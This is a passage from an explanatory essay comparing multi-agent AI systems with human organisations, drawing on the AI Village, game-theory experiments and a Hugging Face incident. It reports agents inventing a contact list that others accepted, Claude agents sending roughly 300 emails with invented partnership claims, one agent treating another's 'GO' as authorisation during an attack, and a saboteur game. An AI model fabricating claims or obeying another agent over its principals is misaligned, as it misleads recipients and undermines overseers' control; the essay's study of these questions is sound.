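Groups of agents can also coordinate better than people do. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says that the strongest models in his team's experiments stay coordinated in groups of over a thousand, while informal human groups typically break apart at a few hundred. Lessons from human groups about structure do not always apply to agents, since clustered networks, which can protect cooperation among people, did worst in Ilami and Heydari's games.

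### Memory and reputation in the AI Village

The AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives each of its agents a computer, a memory file and access to a group chat. Each of the 27 agents runs on a different model, and they have worked on goals such as raising money for charity. Unlike the agents in many AI teams, they are not copies of one another, and they keep records from one day to the next.

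AI agents' memories are unlike people's. As Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent decides what to save after every 40 actions and shortens its memory file when it gets too long. This tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. An agent may later read that it checked a document but have no way of knowing how carefully.

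False beliefs can spread through a group of agents. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how an agent running OpenAI's o3 imagined a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. People spread false rumours too, but members of an organisation can usually ask who has seen the evidence.

The agents also formed opinions of one another, not always accurately. In one game, a secret saboteur had to hide references to eggs in the group's code, and the agents could vote out anyone they suspected. They voted out GPT-5 after DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's messy indentation for a coded message. They also voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. A human organiser confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their decision stand. One of them recorded that Claude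 Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Such a reputation depends on files that the operator controls. Tekofsky notes that retired agents can return with their memories intact. The operator could also restart an agent without its memories, or copy it with them, and it is unclear which of these agents should inherit its reputation. Copying does help researchers, who can start one copy with an old memory file and another without it to see whether a habit comes from the model or from the agent's past. The Village runs only one instance of each model, so it has not settled this question.

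### Stakes and helpfulness

People in organisations have salaries, careers and friendships to lose, so an employee who has ruined one project usually still cares about the next. An agent's stake in a task may end when the task does, which may partly explain why investigators noticed no free-riding in the Hugging Face incident, where many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments thought they had already failed.

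*AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* suggests that scores gave OpenAI's agents a stake that the Village's agents lack. The Village has also given its agents impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, but the post reports that no agent "stepped out of bounds" in pursuing them. It says this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for success.

That account seems too generous. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while working on the poverty project and promoting a game, and that most of these emails contained invented claims about partnerships or users. The Village also differs from OpenAI's tests in that its agents run on many models, always have cybersecurity safeguards on, and can email a help desk. The comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

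Training agents to be helpful creates another difference from human groups. According to Kozobarich, some agents in the sabotage game were very reluctant to play the villain, even though the rules required it. Helpfulness can also make agents too willing to accept one another's instructions, as when one agent took another's "GO" as authorisation during the Hugging Face attack.

Milgram's participants seem to have been more selective about whose instructions they followed. When the experimenter left and put a fellow participant in charge of the shocks, 11 of 20 went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the fellow participant merely suggested the levels. Researchers could run the same comparison on agents, though these samples are small, by changing only whether the agent giving an instruction has the authority to give it.

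### Agents that have read the experiments

Few of Milgram's participants could have known what the experiment was about, but language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of it. An agent in a copy of the experiment may therefore obey because it is repeating the famous result, or refuse because it has recognised the test.

Bin Tareaf separated memory from reasoning by changing what the players could earn. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40.

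Only one of the 12 models set the right threshold for accepting offers, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This is close to what people do in the ordinary game, but it earned the model fewer points in this one. Another model accepted every offer, even when it could have had 40 points instead of 10.

Qwen3-32B also seemed to follow a script in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People often defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always best, and the model cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. Models' answers about whether they recognised a game did not predict which of them would behave this way, so researchers need to change the game itself to find out.

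### Rebuilding human institutions for agents

Many of these differences come from how developers currently set up agents, and developers could change them. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, treat memory, coordination and learning as components that designers can add. Kozobarich reports that AI companies are starting to build memory reviews between sessions and to have separate models grade agents' work. Developers can also add sanctions, and enforced penalties reduced collusion in the Cournot market.

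Reputation could give agents a reason to cooperate even if their only goal is a high score. In the earlier public-goods game, an agent that keeps its 10 units while the other nine contribute everything gets 28 instead of 20, a gain of 8. If the others then exclude it from the next round, it has only its own 10 units instead of 20, a loss of 10. Over the two rounds, it ends up 2 units worse off than if it had contributed.

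A record of past behavior can restrain an agent only if the agent cannot return under a new name and its goal extends beyond the current round. A system could meet both conditions by giving each agent a permanent identity and scoring it over many tasks. It could also attach the record to the company that deploys the agent, since the company cannot erase its record by restarting a program. The company would then have a reason to correct or withdraw a badly behaved agent, whether or not the agent cared about the record.

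When designers add memory or sanctions to a system, agents may not use them as people do, as happened with the punishment option in Bin Tareaf's public-goods game. Designers would therefore have to test each institution on the models that will use it.

Institutions that depend less on human psychology should transfer more easily to multi-agent AI systems. A bank that requires two people to approve a large payment does not have to rely on either person's conscience or reputation. Software can impose the same rule on agents, though the rule will add little protection if both approvers are copies of one model.
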